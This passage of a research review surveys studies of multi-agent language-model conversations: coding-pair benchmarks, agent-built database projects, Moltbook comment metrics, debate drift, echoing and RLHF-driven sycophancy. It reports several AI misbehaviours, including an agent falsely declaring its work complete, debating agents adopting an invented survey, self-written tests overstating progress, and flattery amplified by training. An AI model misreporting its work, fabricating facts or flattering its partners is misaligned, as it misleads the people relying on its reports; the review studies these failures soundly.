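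Endless debate can't explain that result, because the agents didn't debate. The evolved rules also weren't reliably better. In one game, players paid into a common pool, and the program multiplied the total before sharing it out. When the researchers set the multiplier to 0.75, so that every payment destroyed value, the evolved constitution still forced the players to pay, and it became the worst of the methods. The ability to revise its own rules gives a group an advantage when circumstances change only if the group uses that ability.

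### What two programmers gain by talking

In software, researchers can test whether coordination helps by running the code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping parts of the code. Each agent works on a separate copy, sees only its own assignment, and can message its partner at any time. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

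GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks when one agent wrote both features, and on 28% when two agents split them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 26%. When the researchers tried larger groups on a set of 46 tasks, success dropped from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, depending on the model. Plans, questions and status updates each made up nearly a third of these. The messaging does not seem to have hurt the code by using up effort. When Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool, the pairs' success rates did not change significantly. Raising the limit of 100 actions per agent didn't help either, which suggests that the agents were not running out of steps. Most of the loss came from dividing the work, and messaging did not make up for it.

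Pairs that could talk did produce fewer merge conflicts, where both agents had changed the same lines in incompatible ways. But two pieces of code can merge cleanly and still rest on incompatible designs. When a GPT-5 judge sorted the failed runs by symptom, 33% showed both agents building the same thing, 30% showed incompatible designs, and 15% showed repetitive status messages. Cemri and colleagues (2025), who proposed the MAST taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, had also found that misalignment between agents was a major category.

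Agents can send clear, relevant messages that achieve nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner not to add both a section header and the first agent's code, because their two versions would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the header and the first agent's code.

Pairs that coordinated well also sent messages about process, but theirs were very specific. One agent said it would change lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert its own function after line 84. Another agent set out two complete ways to divide the work and asked its partner to pick one. Khatua and colleagues found such exchanges rare. They are useful because they limit what each agent does next, which "we won't conflict" or a third progress report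 does not do.

By May 2026, pairs had nearly caught up with single agents. CooperBench (2026), a report from the same benchmark project, gives results for GPT-5.5 in several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents sharing code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents, one leading, with shared records and a protocol | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
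| The same team without the protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

With the newer model, the gap between one agent and two equal agents was 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. The smaller gap can't be attributed entirely to the model, because these agents could also pull each other's code. In 32% of the equal pairs, this new ability left both agents with identical code, which typically contained one feature and had lost the other.

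The last two rows show that shared records helped a great deal, but making agents keep them up to date did not. The led team had a shared task list, a scratchpad for notes and a protocol under which the lead agent spent turns chasing its partner to mark items on the list as done. Removing the protocol saved time without reducing accuracy. In a smaller test on about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut the number of tasks passed from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut it to 20. With samples this small, only the drop from removing the scratchpad is clearly more than chance.

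In a further experiment, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) replaced live negotiation with a handover, in which one agent finished its part and passed it to the next with a written contract. The handover solved 8 of 14 hard tasks, compared with 5 for a single agent and 2 for agents working in parallel. Fourteen tasks are too few to show that the handover beats working alone, but the results add to the evidence that conversation is an inefficient way for agents to coordinate code.

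### Eighty-four commits about locks

In February 2026, the programmer kiankyars (2026) had six agents (two each of Claude, Codex and Gemini) build a database engine modeled on SQLite, a widely used database program. In two days the agents made 154 commits, or saved changes to the shared code. Of these, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or cleaned up old claims. In a post that Codex drafted, kiankyars describes this as a "coordination tax" of 54.5%.

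The workflow required much of the agents' procedural activity. To keep two agents from doing the same job, each had to create a lock file before starting a task and remove it afterwards. If the claim, the work and the release each get a commit, two thirds of all commits will be coordination even when nothing goes wrong. The actual share was lower, though still more than half. Commits are also a poor measure of effort, since creating a lock takes a moment and the remaining 70 commits had to contain nearly all of the roughly 19,000 lines of code.

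The project's notes are better evidence of drift. The agents' shared progress file grew to 490 lines, and they kept many other notes as well. kiankyars had planned for this kind of growth by assigning a separate Gemini agent to remove duplication, but it ran only once, at the end, and stopped before it had finished. The Mosaic had a similar problem, with nobody to cut the plan. Kozobarich describes the same pattern in the Village, where agents wrote lessons-learned documents, never went back to them, and later learned the same lessons again.

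Still, the agents built an engine that can store, change and look up data, which is more than the Mosaic achieved. kiankyars credits dividing the program into modules with clear boundaries and constantly testing against the real SQLite. The tests let an agent find out within moments whether its code gave the right answer.

### Does a checkable result keep a team on its task?

The database agents could test their work against SQLite, while the designers of the Mosaic had no such outside check. If a query returns the wrong data, writing more documentation cannot correct it. The contrast suggests that teams stay on their subject when something outside the conversation can reject their work.

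CooperBench shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Its tasks have an exact test of success, and pairs of agents still did worse than single agents. But the agents never saw the tests, and in the original setup neither could look at its partner's code, so they had to rely on each other's reports. One agent announced that its implementation was complete, with a checkmark next to each item, although a piece of code it had promised its partner was missing.

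Donations are easy to check too, because the agents can see the total. But if the total stays flat, they can't tell from it whether the appeal was badly written, the link was broken or nobody saw it. An agent can respond with more outreach or with another layer of receipts, and either will look reasonable. A failed database query narrows down the cause much more. The speed and detail of the feedback may therefore matter more than whether a result can be checked in principle.

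A check can also become a substitute for the goal. This happened in the database project, though the problem was much milder than designing a global scavenger hunt that nobody could join. The project ended with 282 passing tests that the agents had written themselves. When kiankyars later tried an independent test suite, the engine passed 64 queries and failed most of a set of more than 1,000, mainly because it did not support the parts of the query language they needed. The agents' own tests were a good guide to whether the existing parts worked, but they gave the agents a misleading picture of how much was left to build.

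Each agent on the database team also followed a fixed loop of claiming one task, writing the code, testing it and sharing the result, while the Village's organizers mostly left the agents to decide how to work. The database team's task was narrow and technical, which leaves less to plan than reducing global poverty does, whether or not anyone can check the answer. Successes are also more likely to become public, because a programmer has more reason to write about a working engine than about a team of agents that spent its time on procedure.

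No known controlled comparison isolates the effect of a checkable result. CooperBench varied how the agents worked together but kept the tests hidden from them. A fairly simple experiment would be to let half of the pairs run the tests on the merged code while they worked, and count how many of their messages were still about plans and status.

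## Measuring how much of the talk is about the subject

To count messages about plans and status, someone has to label every message or trust a model to do it. With millions of messages, researchers more often use measures that a program can calculate without judging what a message is for. The program can compare a comment with the post above it, count the new words each later comment adds, or check whether a group's answers get worse as the discussion goes on. A conversation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

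Much of the data comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents write posts in topic communities and comment on each other's posts. They have no shared task, so Moltbook is an extreme case of a group with little structure.

### Whether a comment belongs to its post

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, gathered 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments from the network's first three weeks. To test whether the comments were about the posts, they compared the words. A program drops common words such as "the" and "on" from both texts, then divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two texts together:

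*J*(comment, post) = words in both texts / words in either text

Two texts can share a few words by chance, so the program also compares the comment with ten randomly chosen posts and subtracts the average:

specificity = *J*(comment, its own post) − average *J*(comment, random posts)

Suppose a post reads "The library should open on Sundays", which leaves the words "library", "open" and "Sundays". Of the four possible comments below, the last is a real one from Moltbook and the others are invented.

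| Comment | Shared words | Different words in total | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundays clash with exams, when students fill the library. | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Version 3 of the scoring table for library Sundays is ready. | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Weekend hours would suit people with office jobs. | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote! | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the first comment's average overlap with random posts is 0.02, its specificity is 0.27. The call for upvotes correctly scores zero, but so does the sensible remark about office jobs. The scoring table scores almost as high as the objection about exams. Specificity can therefore identify comments unrelated to the subject, but it does not separate substance from process talk that mentions the subject.

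In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% had no distinguishing vocabulary in common with their post, and 56% shared no words with it at all. Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the comparison with embeddings, which can match "weekend" with "Sundays". Of the comments without a shared word, 29% were related to their post in meaning. That leaves about 40% of all comments with no link to their post by either test. Longer comments scored higher, and the typical comment had only 22 words or word fragments, so it had few chances to match anything.

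A judge model also sorted 2,000 comments into categories, labeling 28% spam, 22% off-topic, 17% self-promotion and 13% substantive. Shekkizhar and Earle chose the sample by specificity (500 comments with high scores, 1,000 with a score of zero and 500 with negative scores), so these percentages are not rates for the whole platform. The judge found 43% of the high-scoring comments substantive, while spam was the largest category among those that scored zero. This means the word count does track substance to some extent, although a second judge model chose the same category only two thirds of the time.

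### How much each further comment adds

Ten comments can all be about the library and all make the same point. To measure repetition, Shekkizhar and Earle put the comments under a post in order of time and calculated what share of each comment's words was new:

information gain = words in the comment that no earlier comment used / words in the comment

Suppose the comment about exams comes first. If the next comment is "Students never fill the library", only "never" is new, so the information gain is 1/5, or 0.2. If the next comment is the call for upvotes, every word is new and the gain is 1. Because a direct contradiction of the only argument so far gets a low score and spam gets the highest possible score, information gain makes sense only together with a measure of relevance.

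On Moltbook the gain fell steadily, on average over 20,000 posts with at least five comments:

| Comment | New words | New pairs of neighboring words |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 82% | 92% |
| 5th | 63% | 84% |
| 10th | 45% | 69% |
| 15th | 32% | 54% |
| 30th | 10% | 18% |

By the fifteenth comment, two thirds of the words each agent writes have appeared before, but more than half of the word pairs are new. People also make new points mostly with old words, so Shekkizhar and Earle go too far when they conclude that two thirds of what each agent writes has already been said. Any long thread runs low on unused vocabulary, and without the same curve for human threads, it's hard to know how much of the decline in new words is specific to agents.

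The later rows also come from unusual threads, since only posts with many comments have a thirtieth one. Some of the repetition in those rows may come from one agent repeating itself rather than many agents echoing each other. When an agent commented on a post, it did so more than once about a fifth of the time, and one agent left 1,002 comments on a single post.

### Conflicting readings of Moltbook

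Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, looked for formulaic comments instead. They used a program to group 2.4 million English comments into about 3,100 topics. If at least 79% of the comments in a topic were near-copies of others, they counted every comment in that topic as formulaic. By this test, 56% of the English comments were formulaic, or 48% of comments in all languages.

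Dube and colleagues also give a higher figure of 62%, which adds 408,466 comments without a topic. That is exactly the number of comments their language filter had not classified as English, so the higher figure counts every comment in Chinese or Spanish as empty, which nothing in the method supports. Even the 56% is rough, because an original comment counts as formulaic if it is assigned to a repetitive topic, and they did not check the labels against human judgment. Posts were much less formulaic than comments, at under 5%.

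*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) is more favorable to the agents. It uses 61 days of data to compare the embeddings of comments and posts. The average similarity was 0.182 between a comment and its own post, and 0.117 between a comment and a random post. The paper concludes that agents do read what they comment on, and calls the result "drive-by" relevance.

These findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Ayan reports an average, which a minority of comments can raise. If a third of comments had a similarity of 0.31 to their posts and the rest were no more similar than chance, the average would be 0.182. Shekkizhar and Earle also found that comments were more similar to their own posts than to random ones. The evidence fits a platform where a sizable minority of comments respond to the post and most of the others could appear under any post.

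Even the relevant comments rarely led to a conversation. About 93% of the comments in Ayan's data answered a post directly rather than another comment. When one agent had commented on another's posts, the second had commented on the first's posts in fewer than 3% of cases. *Agents in the Wild*, which covers nine days, gives a similar figure of 4.1%. In Shekkizhar and Earle's data, 27% of replies to other comments shared no words with the message they answered, compared with 56% of comments on posts. This may be because the agents that reply to comments are more capable.

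Software is the one subject on which the agents' talk has been compared with people's. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) compares software talk on Moltbook with GitHub Discussions, where human programmers discuss their projects. The agents wrote a lot about security, memory and coordination, but gave fewer concrete details than people did, such as version numbers, error states and steps to reproduce a problem. The agents mostly had nothing to fix, so they had less reason to include such details than people, who often go to GitHub with something broken.

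### Spam and human steering

Much of Moltbook was never meant as conversation. Ayan found that 63% of posts were short strings of code for claiming units of a cryptocurrency-like token. About 16% of comments appeared under these posts, and a comment shares almost no words with a line of code. Shekkizhar and Earle don't mention removing such posts, so their 65% may be somewhat too high as a measure of conversation. In Ayan's data, just 3,504 threads held more than half of all comments, and most of those comments were short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots.

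People also influenced the agents' behavior. Dube and colleagues cite a study by Li, who found signs of human influence in 55% of agents and traced 32% of comments to four accounts. Ayan points out that nobody can tell from the data whether an agent acts alone, follows a person's directions or is a person typing.

Even agents that run by themselves have standing instructions. Most use a program called OpenClaw, which runs them every 30 minutes to four hours and fetches instructions from Moltbook, including "upvote generously" and "prioritise engagement over creation". Dube and colleagues inspected one typical agent and found about 25,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes in its input. A typical post would make up less than 1% of that input. When such an agent posts a bland comment, it may be following its instructions fairly closely. Moltbook is good evidence that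 a busy thread can contain little discussion, but we can't infer much from it about how agents behave without outside direction.

### When a group's answers get worse

A debate over a question with a known answer allows a more direct test. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Focused*, define problem drift as the decay in a group's performance over several turns as it moves away from the task. After each turn, the program scores the group's current answer from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Their measure, FOCUS, is the change from one turn to the next:

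FOCUS(turn *r*) = score after turn *r* − score after turn *r* − 1

Drift over several turns is the sum of the changes in score from each turn to the next. The scores in between cancel out, so the sum equals the last score minus the first. If a group scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 over five turns, the changes are 0, −1, 0 and +1. The total is −1 by the third turn, which means the group has drifted, and 0 by the fifth, which means it has recovered.

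In one debate, three agents discussed what share of Chinese children aged 13 to 15 had been in a fight at school in the past year. They first chose the correct option, 19%. The agent playing a health researcher then cited a nonexistent 2015 survey report that gave 29%, and the agent playing a data analyst at the World Health Organization said the report was reliable. The vote that turn still went to 19%. On the next turn, which has a FOCUS of −1, all three chose 29%, and one praised "the power of collaborative problem-solving".

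The agents stayed on the subject, and every message would score well on specificity. The name "problem drift" is therefore a little misleading, because it covers any decline in the answer, whether the agents left the subject, invented a fact or gave in to each other.

Becker and colleagues ran such debates on ten tasks, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Three agents with different expert roles each wrote one message per turn, then voted. The debates always lasted seven turns, although the agents first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases. The table compares the answer after turn seven with the answer after turn one.

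| Task | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | 13% | 70% |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 27% | 70% |
| Summarizing a news article | 38% | 54% |
| Following precise instructions | 6% | 12% |
| Expert science questions | 8% | 9% |
| Mixed exam questions | 4% | 9% |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | 7% | 9% |
| Moral judgments | 6% | 8% |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 4% | 6% |
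| Algebra word problems | 4% | 5% |

More debates got worse than got better on every task, though the two were nearly equal for science questions. According to the paper's summary, 76 to 89% of debates on the three writing tasks got worse at some point, including those that later recovered, compared with 7 to 21% on the other tasks. The detailed results give 75% for news summaries. Most drifting debates did not return to their earlier quality. The recovery rate was 9% for translations and 45% for moral judgments, the highest of any task.

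Scoring partly explains the gap between writing tasks and the rest. Drift in writing was frequent but mostly small, while drift on questions was rare and complete. For writing, the program measures how closely a text resembles a reference text, so changing one word can lower the score a little and count as drift. In one translation debate, an agent replaced "such a statement" with "such a claim" to sound more formal, but the reference used "statement". On a multiple-choice question, drift counts only when the group switches from a right option to a wrong one.

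The instructions probably encouraged it as well. At every turn, each agent received the instruction "Improve the current solution", even if all three had already agreed. An agent that takes this literally will look for something to change.

Becker and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini on the exam questions, and 59% of its debates ended worse than they began. The group did not keep a right answer for all seven turns in any of the 355 debates. This is hard to believe for a stronger model, and the program may have read or scored the answers incorrectly.

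### What went wrong in 170 debates

To find causes, eight experts in language processing read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the three messages from the turn where the answer got worse and the three from the turn before. The experts could choose several causes from a list that language models had drafted and the researchers had condensed.

| Cause | Debates |
|---|---|
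| Lack of progress (repetition, going in circles) | 35% |
| Low-quality feedback (too critical or too agreeable) | 26% |
| Lack of clarity (overanalysis, trivial changes) | 25% |
| Not doing the task (off-topic, ignoring instructions) | 21% |
| Gaps in knowledge, including invented facts | 16% |
| Errors in logic | 16% |
| Low-quality engagement (little or disconnected participation) | 15% |
| Errors in language | 14% |

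The experts found none of these problems in another 17% of the excerpts. Leaving the task was the fourth most common cause. More often, the agents stayed with the question but had run out of useful things to say about it.

Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the answer has to change first. Becker and colleagues suggest that once a discussion becomes redundant, agents start proposing small changes, some of which make the answer worse. That is plausible, but the experts read only debates that had drifted, and debates that kept their right answers may have been just as repetitive. Only one expert read each excerpt, so we also don't know how often two experts would have agreed on the causes.

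### Detecting and repairing drift

In real use, nobody has the right answer to compare with. DRIFTJudge, the detector that Becker and colleagues propose, is a language model that compares the group's answers from two consecutive turns to detect whether the newer one is worse. On the exam questions, it caught 57% of the declines and raised no alarm on 92% of the other turns. Only 15% of its alarms were right, because real declines are rare. These rates imply about 24 declines in 1,000 turns, of which the detector would catch 14 while raising 78 false alarms.

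DRIFTPolicy tries to repair a debate when a turn makes the answer worse. A fourth agent joins, receives the list of causes and advises the others on how to improve their discussion. Becker and colleagues report that this repaired 31% of drifting cases, a figure they link to weaker agents in their conclusion. The effect was smaller for Llama on the exam questions, where an average of 49 out of 373 debates drifted without help and 40 with it, a reduction of 19%. Running the bad turn again did at least as well, with 36 debates drifting.

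For these counts, the program used the right answers to decide when to step in, and any second attempt will look useful if it comes only after a known mistake. When DRIFTJudge made that decision instead, groups with DRIFTPolicy finished at 60.1% accuracy after seven turns, compared with 55.7% for groups without help. But groups without help had been at 60.3% after their first turn, so DRIFTPolicy roughly offset the accuracy lost by continuing, which is a point in favor of stopping rules. When the agents edited one shared draft instead of voting, Llama's accuracy fell further with DRIFTPolicy than without it.

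Becker and colleagues also tested a version of FOCUS based on meaning, which compares the embedding of each turn's messages with that of the task. It had almost no correlation with the original (0.024, where 1 is a perfect match). Most turns leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged, which limits how strong any correlation could be. Still, how far a group's messages were from the wording of its task barely predicted whether its answer was getting worse.

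### When agents sound more and more alike

Agreement in wording can also be mistaken for a sign of a successful discussion. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models had to agree on a short label for the theme of an online comment. The models talked for one to five rounds, and each could see one-sentence summaries of what the others had said.

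The labels became more alike in wording, with little further change after the fourth round. Their range of meanings also narrowed in groups of three and five, but stayed about the same in pairs. Parfenova and colleagues measured this range with intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways a set of points can vary (one for points along a line, two for points on a sheet). It fell most sharply with the first exchange, as soon as the models had read each other's suggestions.

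Every model also sounded more certain, on average, as the rounds went on. A message's certainty score is the number of words expressing certainty minus the number of hedging words, divided by the message's length in words. "This is clearly hostility" scores 1/4, and "It might be hostility" scores −1/4.

Some narrowing is intended, since a team of annotators needs common labels. But the researchers chose comments on which human annotators had disagreed strongly, and they did not test whether the final labels were better than the first ones. The curves would look much the same whether a group found the best description or copied the first speaker.

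Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, show how badly such measures can mislead. One model playing a designer and another playing a programmer had to write a mathematical game about Fibonacci numbers in the programming language C. The researchers tested 12 pairs of open models in conversations of up to 10,000 rounds. They measured how much of the designer's wording reappeared in the programmer's answer, and how often the code compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program that runs.

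| Pair | Correct game? | Shared wording | Turns with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with itself | From first round to last | Total, for long stretches | 3% |
| Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1 | Lost after 3 rounds | Total, for long stretches | Between 45 and 77% |
| Qwen3 with itself | Never | High but varying | 100% |

The only pair that kept a correct game had by far the lowest share of working code in the table, because most of its messages were instructions for compiling and running the program. The pair with perfect code never wrote the game. Identical wording occurred both in the pair that kept the solution and in one that lost it almost at once. Repetition preserves whatever the agents are repeating, whether or not it is correct. In *What are you talking about*, a blog post on the study, co-author Miroslaw Staron calls high similarity scores a "red flag" for echoing in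 mismatched pairs.

Two other pairs started with a correct game but drifted from it, after 21 and 69 rounds. The designer usually caused the drift by raising a related topic. Of the 12 pairs, none that started without a correct game found one later. Across all the conversations, Fibonacci programs made up only 28% of the topics discussed, while C header files and binomial coefficients (another mathematical topic) made up 25% each. These shares mostly reflect a few very long, repetitive conversations. The study also used only one task, which was open-ended, so people could disagree about what counts as a correct game.

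### Counting messages about procedure

None of these measures gives the share of messages about procedure. The two copies of GPT-5.2 that polished a slogan about climbing grades would have scored well on specificity, and their information gain would have fallen only once they began repeating themselves. FOCUS would have had nothing to score. Counting process talk still requires labels like those Bales's observers assigned, and the closest equivalent for agents is El Kandoussi's flag for comments on the process.

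Other studies label related features of messages rather than whether they are about the subject. Eichhorn and colleagues counted directives, for example, but a directive can be about the question ("test a negative input") or about the group ("everyone wait for my results"). In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), messages are tagged with the sender's intent, and plans dominate the dialogue in one condition.

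*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) uses more detailed categories to code messages between agents that gather materials and build things together in a game. Among messages from Google's Gemini, 39% set a joint target and 36% coordinated the timing of actions. These shares would be alarming in a debate about library hours, but in the game an agent that says when it will bring the stone is helping to get something built. Anyone counting process talk therefore also has to record whether the agents acted on the plan.

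## How training and the absence of a user produce the drift

Developers train chat models to answer a person who wants something. Most explanations of drift start from the absence of that person in conversations between agents. They differ on what takes that person's place, so they predict different kinds of drift, and a few experiments can partly distinguish between the explanations.

### Two assistants and no customer

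An assistant normally begins by finding out what the user needs. If both sides do this, neither has any needs to report, so they can only trade offers, options and templates that might suit somebody. The two copies of GPT-5.2 did this when each asked the other for a job function. If the missing user is the cause, drift should consist mostly of offers and requests for details, and a participant with needs of its own should stop it.

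A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* tried the same setup with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Its copies ended up planning "stakeholder engagement" for AI in schools, though no actual school was involved. One copy wrote a six-step plan, from a kickoff meeting to continual improvement, and invited its partner to name another sector. The partner repeated the six steps with additions such as an advisory board, and also offered to cover more sectors. Another reader ran about 30 such conversations and mostly got bullet points about some future technology.

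Grok and Claude still drifted off the subject when one copy played a user, but that copy was only pretending to be an office worker and had no real spreadsheet. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test, in which a customer agent with a budget and requirements negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had private goals and a score to maximize. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller and ran more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 configurations.

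Often one agent dropped its role and mirrored its partner, which the researchers call echoing. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent began to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, and the hotel agent accepted it. A judge model looked for such lapses and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. The rates varied enormously:

| Customer model | Conversations with echoing |
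|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 to 73%, depending on the goods |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 to 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 10% |

Echoing began after seven or eight turns on average. It was easy to miss because 93% of all the negotiations ended in a deal, and an agent could still reach a deal after changing sides.

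So real needs do not prevent drift, which counts against the simplest version of the missing-user explanation. But customers echoed sellers more often than sellers echoed customers, which supports a modified version. If the only cause were a general habit of imitation, both sides should echo each other about equally. A customer that starts talking like a seller has gone back to serving someone, the role the model was trained for. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect something similar, but their experiment can't confirm it. The sellers were always GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the customers included much weaker models, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models.

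Most models echoed less in medical consultations, which involved no selling, perhaps because doctor and patient have such distinct roles. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with an echoing rate of 30%.

Reasoning before each reply helped little. Echoing occurred in 32.8% of conversations for models that reasoned and 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling customers that they were not responsible for the hotel's success also helped little. The best remedy was a two-field reply form that made the agent state its role before writing its message. With this form, echoing fell to about 9% in 24 configurations that used GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers could not test Gemini models this way for technical reasons. Since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate, comparing the 9% with the overall average exaggerates the benefit.

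### How a small tendency grows over 30 turns

Another explanation is feedback. Ko and Geiping mention that spiritual bliss may occur because each model returns its partner's positive tendencies in a slightly stronger form, and the increases compound.

If 2% of an opening message is praise, and each reply multiplies the previous message's share of praise by a fixed factor, the share after *n* replies is 2% × factor^*n*.

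| Factor per reply | After 10 replies | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1.05 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| 1.10 | 5.2% | 13.5% | 34.9% |

If the share of praise grows by a factor of 1.10 with each reply, the first step, from 2% to 2.2%, is hard to notice, but praise makes up about a third of the thirtieth reply. A user who brought the conversation back to business every five replies, and the praise back to 2%, would keep it below 3.3%. Feedback and the missing user are therefore complementary explanations more than competing ones, since a user with something to get done keeps interrupting the compounding.

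The factors are invented, but transcripts show this kind of escalation. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a long conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, discuss their own nature. Claude called one of Kimi's metaphors "exquisite" and was "completely captivated" by the next. Kimi was "breathless" and later "stunned", after which Claude was "reeling with recognition". Each elaborated on the other's images, moving from mirrors to violins to weather systems to melting snowflakes.

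Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, measured the grammatical part of this process. For each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, they gave copies of the model 17 different speaking styles and had every pair of styles discuss what makes a day good. They then checked whether the constructions one speaker used late in a conversation were more likely to have appeared in its partner's early messages than in the early messages of a random other conversation. Both models borrowed constructions from their partners. In a further 520 conversations per model between one pair of styles, the two speakers' grammar grew more alike from each 200-word stretch to the next, with the fastest change at the start.

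However, two speakers can grow more alike without escalating, because they can meet in the middle and stay there. People also borrow each other's constructions. In the same analysis, the effect was slightly smaller for GPT-4o than in recorded telephone calls between people, which do not usually escalate. The study also excluded conversations that had fallen into repeating patterns (12 of the first 136 with GPT-4o), where feedback may have been strongest.

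Opinions don't seem to escalate as tone does. Ko and Geiping asked each agent after every turn to rate its support for the proposal under debate from 1 to 5. When copies of a model had no assigned side, they settled at a level typical of that model and did not move toward the extremes. Grok was more supportive, while Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint.

If each reply keeps 90% of the partner's level of praise and adds 2 percentage points of its own, the level climbs toward 20% and stops there. If each reply keeps only half and adds the same 2 points, the level stops at 4%. Weak feedback can therefore produce a stable habit that differs from model to model. The level grows at an increasing rate only when each reply multiplies the partner's level by more than 1. No one has measured which kind of feedback produced the bliss conversations.

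People in meetings often do things that would break such a chain. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and public debates for 30 turns each. A judge model looked for ten kinds of behavior, including interruptions, evasive answers, misunderstandings and persistent disagreement. With ordinary instructions, the models' continuations contained almost none of these behaviors. The real continuations scored 5.7 out of 10 for collaboration, and the models' scored much higher.

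The shortage is hard to correct. When Kamoi and colleagues asked models to show this behavior as often as people did in the human meetings, the models produced too much of it. A version of GPT-4.1 they trained on human conversations overproduced a few types, mainly repetition. The labels are rough, since two human annotators barely agreed on individual turns (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but labeling errors probably don't explain a gap this large.

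Repetition was one of the ten behaviors, so with ordinary instructions the models also repeated themselves less than people did. They were continuing a real meeting, with an agenda and 30 earlier turns. This suggests that 30 turns of conversation don't inevitably lead to the loops seen in self-play, and that having a subject matters a great deal. However, one model wrote all the speakers in these simulations, so separate agents might behave differently.

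### What preference training rewards

The initial tendency toward agreement and flattery that feedback acts on most likely comes from preference training. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and adjust the chat model toward answers with a high predicted reward. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the model learns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it is talking to.

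Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*:

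new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(β*r*(*y*))

Here β stands for how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and people prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2). If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that agreed 25% of the time before training will agree 33% of the time with β = 1 and 63% with β = 4. If people had preferred the correction 60% of the time, agreement would have fallen to 6% with β = 4. Training can thus turn a mild preference in either direction into a strong habit.

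If the model never agreed with a mistake, training has no agreement to amplify. Sycophancy should therefore grow most where the model was unsure, such as on open questions about consciousness or the right way to live.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement gets a higher reward than correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that gave in and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that gave in scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those questions and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but corrections scored higher on most questions.

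People may favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

Applying findings about users to agents requires a small inference. A model that has learned to agree with users will probably agree with a partner that takes the user's place. This predicts praise and early agreement, but not contracts in numbered versions. People may well reward tidy headings, options and next steps too, which would help explain the drift into procedure. But the measured rewards were for agreement, and nobody has traced the templates back to preference training in the same way.

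### OLMo at successive stages of training

If preference training caused the drift, a model should drift more after that training than before it. The OLMo models allow a rough test because *models have some pretty funny attractor states* includes conversations from copies saved at successive stages of training.

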